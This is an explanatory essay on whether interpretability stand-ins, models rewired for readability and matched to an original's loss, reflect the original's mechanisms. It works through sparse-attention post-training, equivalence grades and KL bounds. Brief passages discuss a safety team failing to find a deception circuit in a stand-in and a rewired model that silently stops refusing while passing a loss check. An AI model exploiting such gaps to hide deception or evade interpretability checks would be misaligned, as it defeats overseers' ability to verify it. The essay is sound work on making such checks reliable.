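# Can a model rewired for interpretability, and matched on loss, stand in for the original?

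## What a stand-in model is and which claims depend on it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network turns an input into an output by examining its internal numbers as well as its behaviour. Most of the work concerns large language models, which are very hard to read, so some researchers change the model to make it easier. They cut most of the connections, or remove an operation that mixes everything with everything else, train the network until it predicts text about as well as before, and then study the altered version. Here, the *original model* is the network one wants to understand, and the *rewired model* is the version altered for easier reading. The rewired model is a *stand-in* when someone studies it and claims that the findings hold for the original.

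Suppose the rewired model closes brackets correctly, and a researcher finds that it uses only four components to do so. The original also closes brackets correctly, and its average prediction error on a test set is the same to two decimal places. The researcher still can't conclude that the original closes brackets in the same four steps, because it may do so some other way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem and list it as open.

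### What is inside a language model, and how researchers test it

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to lower the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ | …) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. A loss of 3 nats means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the true next tokens was about 5 percent. Two models have a *loss match* when their average losses on a given dataset are equal within a stated tolerance.

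The loss depends on one entry of each predicted distribution, the entry for the token that came next. To compare the whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, with p from the original and q from the rewired model, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Two models can have the same loss even when the KL divergence between them is large. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the text is two tokens long. If one model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, both have a mean loss of 0.92 nats, but the KL divergence between them is 0.83 nats at each position.

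Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds something back. As Barez and colleagues write it, leaving out normalisation,

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the stream before the layer and h″ the stream after it. The attention part consists of several attention heads. A head moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over the earlier ones, summing to one, and adds in a mixture of what it finds there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately and transforms what is already there.

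Everything in the stream is a sum, but two things make it hard to read off what each part contributed. The first is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions, so that features share neurons and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven for large models, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons. The second is layer normalisation, which divides the stream by its standard deviation before each part reads it. Every component changes that divisor a little, so each one affects almost every component after it, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out.

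Researchers hope to find a *mechanism*, the internal steps by which the network gets from input to output. They usually describe it as a *circuit*, a subset of the components and connections that carries out one task. The standard example is induction. In a text that runs A B C A B, one attention head marks each position with the token just before it. A second head uses those marks to find what followed the earlier B, and raises the score of C.

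A proposed circuit needs a causal test. *Ablation* switches off a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, to see what changes. *Activation patching* copies in a value from a run on some other input. Either way the researcher picks a measure M of the output, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and computes

effect of S on input x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with the values in S replaced)

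A circuit is necessary if ablating it ruins the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit carries values from a corrupted input. Few real circuits are small and also meet both conditions. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit usually accounts for 60 to 80 percent of behavioural variance. A finding from a stand-in may therefore be incomplete even for the stand-in itself, before anyone applies it to the original.

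### Three ways to get a rewired model

The most direct way to make a stand-in is to fine-tune the original, continuing its training while changing its structure. Baroni and colleagues did this with the four sizes of GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. They replaced the normalisation layers one at a time with a fixed linear rescaling and trained for a while after each removal. Other researchers have used fine-tuning to make attention sparse, so that each head draws on only a few positions. The rewired model starts from the original's weights, which gives some reason to expect the two to work similarly. But the extra training rewards low loss, and that objective does not favour the original mechanism over a different one with the same loss. Extra training can also change a model's internals without any rewiring, so Baroni and colleagues trained a *fine-tuned control*, the original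 given the same number of further steps with its normalisation left in place.

A second way is to train a new model from scratch under a constraint until it reaches the same loss as the original. Barez and colleagues describe weight-sparse transformers, which are trained by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest versions, fewer than 1 percent of the weights are nonzero, and the circuits for particular tasks become much smaller. The rewired model shares only its training data, general architecture and loss with any dense original.

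Another option is to keep most of the original and replace only the hard parts with imitations. A *replacement layer*, such as a transcoder, is a sparse module that takes the same input as one layer of the original and learns to predict that layer's output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a reason to expect better of this method: each replacement has to reproduce the original's residual stream after a single step, which leaves little room for its computation to diverge in between. Some divergence is still possible, and the same note contains a small example in which a transcoder memorises a data point that the original function does not treat specially.

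### Grades of sameness

Two models can be "the same" in several senses, and equal average loss is the weakest. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of an information-processing system from the algorithm that achieves it and the physical or architectural means of carrying it out. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) applies these levels to language models and places next-token prediction at the top, because most language models share that goal whatever their design. If two models also match on loss, they reach the goal equally well on average. Many different networks can do that, and the set of all models of a given class within some tolerance of a reference loss is called the Rashomon set.

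Matching the original's outputs is a stronger requirement than matching its loss. The clearest definitions come from computer security, where an attacker tries to copy a model by sending it queries. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two goals that people often confuse. Accuracy is the probability, over labelled examples, that the copy gives the correct label. Fidelity is the probability, over inputs from some chosen distribution, that the copy gives the same label as the original, right or wrong. The two goals conflict whenever the original makes mistakes, since a faithful copy has to repeat them. Loss, like accuracy, compares a model's outputs with the correct answers, while KL divergence, like fidelity, compares them with the original's outputs. A lower loss than the original's therefore doesn't make a rewired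 model a closer match. It means the model has stopped making some of the original's errors, which is a warning sign for a stand-in even though it would improve a product.

Fidelity is always relative to some distribution of inputs, so the next grade is whether the two models still agree when the inputs change. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gives an example in *What is Cognitive Science?* An unknown box emits electrical spikes, and a double spike nearly always comes before a single one, except after one particular longer pattern. A simulation could easily reproduce this for as long as anyone watched. But the box is transmitting English in Morse code, where the double spike is the letter i, the single spike is e, and the longer pattern is c. The regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box were set to send German, the rule would vanish from its output, but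 the simulation would keep producing the old pattern.

Centaur, a recent language model, has the same problem. It was fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts people's choices on held-out tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur often still fits the original human choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, even though people would then choose differently.

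The strictest form of this grade is what Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, meaning that Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input. Testing cannot establish it for a large network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some very small networks return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so a tester who sees only outputs may need a huge number of queries to find one of the exceptions. For a network 12 units wide that takes 8-bit pixel values, their bound is about four billion queries. Having both sets of weights does not solve the problem in general, because deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in the worst case. In practice, then, a finding that two models agree on changed inputs covers only the changes that someone tested.

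Even perfect agreement would leave the bracket question open. Olah's comparison is with sorting algorithms. Given the list 4 2 3 1, insertion sort takes the items in turn and slots each into place among those before it, so the list becomes 2 4 3 1, then 2 3 4 1, then 1 2 3 4. Merge sort puts each half in order first, giving 2 4 1 3, and then merges the halves into 1 2 3 4. The two programs return the same answer on every list. But if we ablate the last step of each, insertion sort returns 2 3 4 1, with one item out of place, and merge sort returns 2 4 1 3, two sorted halves. Someone who had studied only merge sort, and assumed the findings held for sorting in general, would have predicted the wrong failure for insertion sort.

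Pylyshyn calls this the difference between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines the strong version: every intermediate state of one procedure has exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever the first procedure moves from one state to another, the second moves between the counterparts. Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer receives a number n and returns (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n. One hypothesis is that the computer adds n at the end, and a rival is that it adds 2n − n. Both predict the same outputs. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about which states the machine passes through, so at most one of them is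 true, and that no amount of input–output evidence could show which.

Buller's objection seems right for anyone who means to intervene on the machine. Flanagan's tolerance does no harm if the goal is only to predict the machine's answers. The same example also illustrates the previous grade. For n from 1 to 5 the long product is zero, so the computer returns n. A tester who stopped at 5 would have found complete agreement with a program that returns its input unchanged, but at 6 the computer's answer is 126.

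Requiring a rewired model to have the same weights as the original would be too strict, even for the strongest grade. Jagielski and colleagues note that in a network with the common ReLU activation function, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant, or shuffle the order of the neurons, without changing the network's behavior. Pylyshyn's own standard is awkward too. In Richardson and colleagues' account, it requires the same algorithm running on the same basic operations, and they set it aside as unattainable between brains and computers. (They rename it "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser notion of their own; here "strong" has Pylyshyn's meaning.) Two transformers are much more alike than a transformer and a brain, but rewiring changes the basic operations on purpose. A GPT-2 that no longer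 divides by a standard deviation fails Pylyshyn's test if one describes it at that level of detail. A claim of "same algorithm" therefore has to specify a level of description, which here is which components pass which information in which order, whatever the arithmetic underneath. A stand-in is *faithful* if it matches the original's outputs and also reflects the mechanism the original uses at that level.

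Psychologists could observe only behaviour, so they had to infer the steps in between from indirect evidence such as reaction times. Interpretability researchers can record and overwrite every internal value in both networks, so they can at least test for the top grade experimentally.

### What the stand-in is for

Which grade a researcher needs depends on what the finding is meant to support. Some questions are about transformers in general, such as whether a language model can work without normalisation or close brackets with four components. The rewired model is itself a transformer, so a positive answer in that one model is enough, and the loss match only shows that the model is a competent example of its kind. This is the first use Baroni and colleagues mention for their GPT-2 models, which can be studied in their own right to learn about language models. However, showing that a transformer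 can do something one way does not show that transformers generally do it that way. Training a model to be sparse may well produce solutions that unconstrained training never would, and one example cannot show how common those solutions are.

The second use of a stand-in is to explain one particular deployed model. Baroni and colleagues allow this because the internals are similar, but add that the models "should be used with caution as similarity is not exact". If the claim is only about behaviour, such as that the original will refuse a certain class of request, the two models need only agree closely on requests of that class, and it would usually be simpler to test the original. A claim about mechanism requires the two models to use the same algorithm, though not across the whole network. The researcher with the bracket circuit needs both models to close brackets by the same steps, but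 doesn't need them to handle French verbs the same way.

Claims that a circuit is absent depend most on the stand-in. If a researcher finds a circuit in the rewired model, they can look for it in the original and use ablation there to confirm or refute it, but a search that finds nothing gives them no specific circuit to test. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety team that finds no deception circuit in a stand-in. The original may produce the same outputs by another route, so the team can report only that it did not find the mechanism in the stand-in. That is very little to go on when deciding whether to release a model, though this is the kind of claim for which people would most like to use a stand-in.

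The third purpose is to deploy the rewired model itself. It then doesn't stand in for another model, because the network that researchers examined is the one people use. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in a 2019 article, which urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. Rudin argued that a separate explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equal to it and make it unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users cannot tell where. Rudin also disputed that interpretability has to reduce accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, such as the records behind criminal-risk scores. Language models are far from that setting, and for years the loss of accuracy looked prohibitive.

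The newest evidence makes the penalty for building in interpretability look smaller. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters from the Guide Labs team. The team inserted a module between the transformer and the final layer, which scores the next token. The module expresses the model's state as a sum of concepts, using a library of more than 33,000 that the team built by labelling documents. Each output score then breaks down exactly into contributions from those concepts plus a remainder, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept directly. The module takes up 4 percent of the parameters. The penalty for including it stayed small and did not grow in training runs across three orders of magnitude of computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average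 benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

So Rudin's option is now real for language models of modest size, with limits. The exact breakdown covers only the last step, from concepts to output, and does not show how the underlying transformer arrives at those concepts. The comparison is also with other open models of about eight billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems in use. And a developer has to be willing to switch. Barez and colleagues observe that deployed systems still rely on conventional dense networks, and they expect after-the-fact analysis to stay important in the medium term. Anyone who uses a related, more readable model to explain one of those systems still has to show that the two work alike.

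## Rewiring a model while holding its loss fixed

Attention is a natural part of a language model to simplify because it is the only part that moves information between tokens. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two existing language models to remove more than 99 percent of their attention connections, while keeping each model's average loss within a few hundredths of a nat of its starting value.

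An attention edge is a link, within one head, from a token position to itself or to an earlier position. Ordinary attention uses every edge, because a head gets its weights by passing a score for each position through the softmax function, whose outputs can be tiny but never exactly zero. A penalty on large weights would therefore still leave a little information flowing along every edge. To switch edges off completely, the team gave each one a gate.

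### Gates on the edges

For each position, a head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. When position i attends to position j, the score is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ. The sparse layer uses that same score to draw a gate at random:

Aᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(σ(qᵢ·kⱼ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The gate is 1 (open) with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ) and 0 (closed) otherwise. The head's output is the usual weighted mixture of values, minus the closed edges:

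[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d)] V

Here Q, K and V collect the vectors for all positions, d is the length of a key vector, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

A GPT-2 head has d = 64, so it divides the scores by 8 before the softmax. If one position can attend to three others, with scores of 5, −5 and −5, the softmax weights are 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18. An ordinary head would therefore draw more than a third of its mixture from the two low-scoring positions. The gates open with probabilities 0.993, 0.007 and 0.007, so nearly always only the first value gets through, still with its weight of 0.64. The weights no longer sum to one because the mask comes after the softmax, and closing a gate doesn't redistribute its weight.

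Adding up the gate probabilities gives the expected number of open edges:

E|A| = Σᵢⱼ σ(qᵢ·kⱼ)

In the example this is 1.007. The sum changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can push it down. Drawing a gate gives an abrupt yes or no, so for that step the team used the Gumbel-softmax trick, a standard approximation that gives usable gradients. Draye and colleagues rejected the simpler design of keeping the k highest-scoring edges for each position, because someone has to choose k in advance and the model then can't use more edges in one head or context than in another.

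The rest of the layer is unchanged, so the original's weights load directly. But the rewired model does not start out computing the same function, because some gates close at random from the first step and disturb the predictions. Adding a positive constant inside σ would have started training with every gate open. The team found this unnecessary because the models recovered their original performance within a small number of steps. That is sensible if the goal is a good sparse model, but for a stand-in the constant seems worth adding. Training could then remove edges from a working copy of the original, without first having to repair early damage in ways that may differ from how the original works.

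### The constraint on the loss

The usual way to encourage sparsity is to add a penalty with a fixed weight and find out afterwards how much performance it cost. Draye and colleagues instead fixed the acceptable loss first and asked for the fewest edges that would meet it:

minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ

The sum runs over layers, CE is the cross-entropy loss and τ is the target. To solve this they used a multiplier λ:

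max over λ > 0, min over θ, of [Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ)]

Training alternates between adjusting the weights θ to make the bracket smaller and adjusting λ to make it larger. The second step raises λ when the loss is above the target and lowers it when the loss is below. For OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the target was 2.29. At a loss of 2.35, λ rises and lowering the loss takes priority over removing edges. At 2.25, λ falls and training goes back to closing gates. When OLMo's loss spiked at around 100,000 steps, the pressure for sparsity eased automatically and the model recovered.

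| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Training text | OpenWebText | Dolma |
| Passage length | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Weights trained | all | low-rank updates |
| Training steps | 1.2 million | 400,000 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Final loss | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Attention edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

A 64-token passage gives each head 2,080 possible edges, so the sparse GPT-2 uses about five of them per head. In OLMo, whose passages are longer, 0.44 percent is roughly one edge per token in each head. The team also found that the sparse OLMo performed comparably to the original on a range of standard benchmarks.

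Both models finished almost exactly at the target loss because training closes more gates whenever the loss falls below the target. The builders chose that target in advance. Training would have reached it whether it preserved the original's mechanisms or replaced all of them, as long as some sparse network with that loss was within reach, so the match isn't evidence that the mechanisms were preserved or that they were replaced.

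### What the builder's choices protect

If matching the loss gives no evidence about mechanism, any resemblance to the original has to come from the rest of the method. The most visible choice is how far the loss may rise. The targets allow an increase of 0.02 nats for GPT-2 and 0.05 for OLMo, although the paper's abstract describes the original loss as retained. A looser target speeds up training but risks worse predictions, and even a small average increase can hide a large one on rare kinds of text.

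The dataset determines which predictions the constraint covers. Draye and colleagues trained OLMo on Dolma, the same collection its developers had used. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so they trained the sparse GPT-2 on OpenWebText, an open imitation. A model can lower its loss just by adapting to new text, or to short passages. Under the constraint, training offsets any such gain by closing more gates until the loss is back at 3.50. The final loss could therefore combine an improvement from extra training with a larger increase from the missing edges. Training the dense GPT-2 for the same 1.2 million steps would separate the two effects by showing how far its loss falls below 3.48. The paper compares its sparse models only with the untouched originals, so sparsity may increase loss by more than the reported 0.02 nats.

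The loss can only reward attention that fits within a training passage. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at once, but in a 64-token passage no edge spans more than 63. If a head in the original model finds a name from 300 tokens back, the extra training doesn't reward that ability, and nothing in the objective preserves it. OLMo's 512-token passages protect more of this long-range attention. The team say that tasks needing very dense or long-range attention deserve a fuller study.

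The OLMo experiment used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) to save computing power. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. This restricts how the weights can change, but too loosely here to ensure that the mechanism stays close to the original's. The correction has rank 400 in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and it applies to the MLP layers as well as to attention, so the MLPs can take over work that attention used to do. GPT-2 had no such restriction, because every weight was trainable.

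The most useful safeguard for a stand-in is a distillation term, which the paper mentions only briefly. It penalises the KL divergence between the original's predictions and the sparse model's. The team found that it made training more stable, and they say it ensures that behaviour stays unchanged. That is too strong, because training can trade the penalty against other terms, but the penalty does discourage changes in behaviour. Unlike the loss constraint, it penalises the model even for correcting the original's mistakes. It also discourages the trade described above, in which the model improves by adapting to new text and then uses the gain to close gates, because adapting moves its predictions away from the original's.

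Someone building a stand-in could go further and constrain the KL divergence instead of the loss, minimizing the number of edges while keeping the average divergence below some ε. A loss target makes more sense for a model that people will use in its own right, which is closer to what Draye and colleagues wanted. Even a divergence of zero wouldn't show that the two models work the same way, since two sorting programs can give the same output on every list while using different algorithms.

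### How much simpler the circuits became

The case for this rewiring is that it simplifies the model's circuits. In one test, the model reads a string of letters, AJEFCKLMOPQRSTVWZS, then the same string without its last letter, which it has to predict. The researchers used activation patching to rank every attention head by its effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. They then froze all but the top-ranked heads and counted how many were needed to recover 90 percent of that preference. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse version needed 9. Those 9 also showed a cleaner induction pattern, with each token attending to one earlier position at a fixed distance.

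That comparison uses a single prompt, and one that favors the sparse model. The team also averaged over 20 prompts on several standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and should continue with John. In the Greater Than task, it reads that something lasted from the year 1363 to 13–, and should pick an ending of 64 or more. The team tested OLMo on a longer version of the first task and on completing the documentation of a Python function. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. For each model, the team tried freezing the components outside the circuit at zero and at their average value, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

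Those figures come from ranking the components separately for each sentence. When the team used one ranking for a whole task, the results were mostly similar, but on Greater Than the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different sentences of the same task. If so, the rewiring changed how the model organises that task, and researchers could not assume that a circuit found from a few sentences in the sparse model covers the other sentences, let alone the original model.

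The team also looked at finer detail in GPT-2, using cross-layer transcoders. These are replacement layers whose features read the input of one MLP and write to the outputs of that MLP and later ones. An attribution graph shows how strongly each feature active on a given prompt drives the later ones. For a link between two features, the strength is

a = f J g

where f is the direction the earlier feature writes, g is the direction the later one reads, and J describes how a small change travels between them with the nonlinear steps held fixed. To find one head's share of the link, the team froze that head, computed the strength again and took the difference. In the dense model, dozens of heads may share one link. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs to account for 90 percent of a link's strength. The computing time for a graph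 also fell from hours to minutes, because closed edges have a share of exactly zero and nobody has to calculate it.

On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five query–key pairs in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the effect from the features for "large" to the answer "small". More than forty heads were needed for the same share in the dense model. All five pairs move information from the position of "large" to the last position, and the keys that attract this attention depend on features for both "large" and "opposite". The team support this account by noting that it agrees with another group's published analysis of an "opposite of" prompt. They also analyzed the dense GPT-2 they started from, but found a much more complicated circuit, so the clear account of the sparse model has not been confirmed in the original.

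### Whether the missing edges were redundant

Draye and colleagues also draw a conclusion about the original models. They write that if attention can do without more than 99 percent of its edges, this suggests that "much of its computation is redundant". Barez and colleagues, whose survey Draye co-authored, write a little more cautiously that many attention patterns "may be redundant noise".

A transformer the size of GPT-2 can reach a loss of 3.50 on short passages with about five edges per head, so predicting text that well does not require dense attention. But retraining makes it hard to tell whether the original model's edges were redundant, meaning that they contributed little to what that model computed.

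An attention head might take half its mixture from each of two positions. If both positions hold the same information, closing one edge removes only a duplicate. The head's output halves, and training can compensate by doubling the weights that read it. If the positions hold different facts and the model needs both, training can teach an earlier layer to copy one fact to the other's position, so that one edge carries both. The model ends up with one edge fewer and the same loss in both cases, but in the second, the original model needed the closed edge, and the sparse model now performs that edge's function in a different place and order.

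This sort of bundling happens in the "opposite" example, where the position of "large" must already have received information about "opposite" before the five edges read from it. The original model may or may not gather the information there too. Older evidence also suggests that a few edges can carry information from many sources. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) tested text classifiers and found that sparse attention might pick out influential intermediate representations, but that these did not trace back to a small set of influential input words. If anything, sparsity made attention less plausible as an explanation of the model's decisions. An earlier study by Treviso and Martins had found sparsity helpful on a different measure, so the question isn't settled, but the 2021 result fits how transformers work, since after a few layers each position holds a mixture of what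 came before it.

The sparse-attention experiments contain some evidence against the stronger claim. The models had to recover after the first random gates closed, so the original weights did not work equally well without those edges. And when the team looked for the copy circuit in the original model, they needed 61 heads. If most of those had been idle, the same procedure should have been able to drop them. But the procedure ranks heads one at a time. If two heads can each do a job alone, removing either one has little effect, so the ranking may miss a smaller circuit that would have been enough.

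In their conclusion, the team describes the pretrained model as free to "reorganise its connectivity" during the extra training. That seems the better description, and it weakens the inference that the closed edges were redundant, because a reorganised network is poor evidence of what its old connections were doing. A direct test would be to close the same edges in the original model, leave its weights alone and measure the loss. If the loss barely changed, the edges were redundant on that text, though they might still matter elsewhere. As Barez and colleagues note, components outside a circuit can handle edge cases or make a computation more robust, and an average loss gives little weight to either.

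### Which mechanisms the team compared

The paper's clearest comparison is on a toy problem. The team trained two small transformers, one dense and one sparse, to add two-digit numbers. Each had four layers with one head per layer, and both got the sums right. In the dense model, attention spread over nearly everything. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer attended to the input digits in its column in the first layer and, if the sum had a carry, to the carry in the second.

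The toy models show that two models can do a task equally well with very different attention. The experiment can't show that the dense model uses the algorithm seen in the sparse one, because the team trained the two separately from scratch. It also can't show that their algorithms differ. A dense network could add by columns and carry while spreading the intermediate results over many positions, and the attention pattern alone would not reveal it.

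In their main experiments on language models, Draye and colleagues compare circuits by size, counting how many heads and edges each model needs for a task. We can't tell from those counts whether the sparse model's nine copy heads are among the original's 61. If the sparse circuit were the original one with its idle parts removed, nearly all of its heads and edges should also be in the original circuit.

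A partial overlap in heads would prove little, because the original's circuit is so large: nine heads picked at random from GPT-2's 144 would be expected to include about four of the 61. Even a complete overlap would show only that the two circuits use the same heads, which may do different jobs in each model. Different heads may also do the same job, so a lack of overlap would not rule out a match. A direct test would be to take a circuit from the sparse model, intervene on the corresponding parts of the original and see whether the effects agree. The team did not run this test. They measured how simple each model's circuits were, which answers their question about whether sparsity makes a model easier to interpret.

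Agreement at one level may not carry over to the next, either. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined when open language models can explain closed ones. It found that a surrogate could match a model's predictions, or even its mechanism, without matching its attributions, the credit an analysis assigns for an output. The paper recommends validating a surrogate at the level of the intended analysis. For the sparse GPT-2, that would mean checking the nine-head copy circuit and the feature graph behind "small" separately in the original, because confirming the first would not confirm the second.

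## What an equal average loss guarantees

Matching two models on loss falls far short of guaranteeing that they make nearly the same predictions, even when the gap is as small as the 0.02 nats between the sparse GPT-2 and its original.

### Equal distance from the data

In any context, real text continues with some tokens more often than others. Call that distribution d. A model that predicts p has an expected loss there of

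−Σ_y d(y) log p(y) = H(d) + KL(d ‖ p)

The entropy, H(d) = −Σ_y d(y) log d(y), is the unpredictability of the text itself, and no model can get below it. The KL divergence is the excess, the part of the loss that comes from the model's own errors. When two models read the same text, the entropy is the same for both, so equal losses mean equal average excess:

average KL(d ‖ p) = average KL(d ‖ q)

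An equal average loss means that the original and the rewired model predict the data equally well on average, but their predictions don't have to be similar to each other.

The excess does set some limit. Total variation, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any set of next tokens. It runs from 0 to 1 and obeys the triangle inequality. Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL: TV ≤ √(KL/2), with KL in nats. Going from one model to the data and from there to the other model gives

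TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(d ‖ p)/2) + √(KL(d ‖ q)/2)

The same bound holds for averages over many contexts, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. If each model has an excess of 0.02 nats, each term is 0.1, so the predictions differ by at most 0.2 in total variation on average. If each has an excess of 0.5 nats, the terms add up to 1. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

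The 0.02 nats between the sparse GPT-2 and its original is the difference between their losses, not the excess of either model, and it could be zero while both had a large excess. We can't calculate the excess exactly because nobody knows the exact entropy of English text, but any better model gives a minimum for it. If a larger model with the same vocabulary scores half a nat lower on the same text, the smaller model's excess is at least half a nat, which is already enough that the bound rules nothing out.

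A loss match is better evidence that the two models agree when the original is a very good model. If the original predicted text perfectly, d would equal p, and the gap in loss would be KL(p ‖ q), the divergence of the rewired model from the original. Researchers can create this situation by sampling text from the original at its own probabilities and measuring both models' losses on it. The average gap then estimates KL(p ‖ q), at least for the kind of text the original generates.

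Even at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the rewired model could differ visibly from the original. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the most probable next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. For small changes, this rate was about κ√KL, with κ between 0.13 and 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At 0.02 nats, the top token would therefore differ at about 2 to 8 percent of positions.

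The square root arises because a small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε but raises the KL divergence only in proportion to ε². Decisions therefore start to change while the divergence still looks negligible. Felicio studied the effects of compression and of added noise, and cautions that fine-tuned models may behave differently, so the 2 to 8 percent range is only a rough guide for a rewired model.

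### What fits inside a small tolerance

Two models can have equal average losses even if their errors fall in different places, as in the earlier two-token example. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.4 in another, and a second model does the reverse. Both have a mean loss of (0.105 + 0.916)/2 = 0.511 nats. If there is only one alternative token, the models prefer different tokens in both contexts, and the total variation between them is 0.5. If the correct token always follows, the entropy is zero, so all 0.511 nats are excess loss and the bound does not limit how much the models can differ.

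Something close to this happens in real models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with quantized copies, whose weights are stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. On Wikipedia text, the copy's log-probabilities for the correct tokens looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Such noise cancels in the average, however large it is. The team treat this as an analogy for compression, since they did not establish that the changes are random noise.

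A tolerance on average loss also allows large changes if they are rare enough. The table shows how much a rewired model's loss can rise on a given share of tokens, with the rest unchanged, before its average loss rises by 0.02 nats.

| Share of tokens affected | Rise in loss on each | Probability of the correct token falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 nats | 1.2 |
| 1% | 2 nats | 7.4 |
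| 0.1% | 20 nats | 485 million |

If a token's loss rises by 20 nats, its probability falls from 0.97 to about two in a billion. Suppose the original model declines a certain kind of request, and the tokens that open those refusals make up one in a thousand tokens of the test text. A 20-nat rise on those tokens would add only 0.02 nats to the average loss, so the rewired model could stop refusing altogether and still pass. It could match the original's loss exactly if extra training had improved its predictions on all other tokens by an average of about 0.02 nats.

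A behaviour that makes up one token in a million has almost no effect on the average loss. Many behaviours that safety researchers care about are at least that rare in ordinary text.

### How much equally good models disagree

Accuracy has the same weakness as loss. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 11 percent of inputs can disagree on anywhere from 0 percent of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 22 percent, if they never err on the same input.

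Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, trained image classifiers that had about that error rate. They used several optimisation algorithms, with the same starting weights and the same batches of data. Any two of the resulting networks disagreed on about 8 percent of test images. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on nearly 20 percent. So the networks shared many mistakes, but they were clearly different functions.

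*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for a model and its quantized copy. If both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. At 60 percent accuracy, that is 20 to 60 percent. The range narrows as accuracy approaches 100 percent, so equal scores are most informative on tasks where both models get nearly every question right.

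A loss match places the rewired model in the original's Rashomon set. For an original h₀, a tolerance ε and a class of models 𝓗, the set is

R = {h in 𝓗 : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε}

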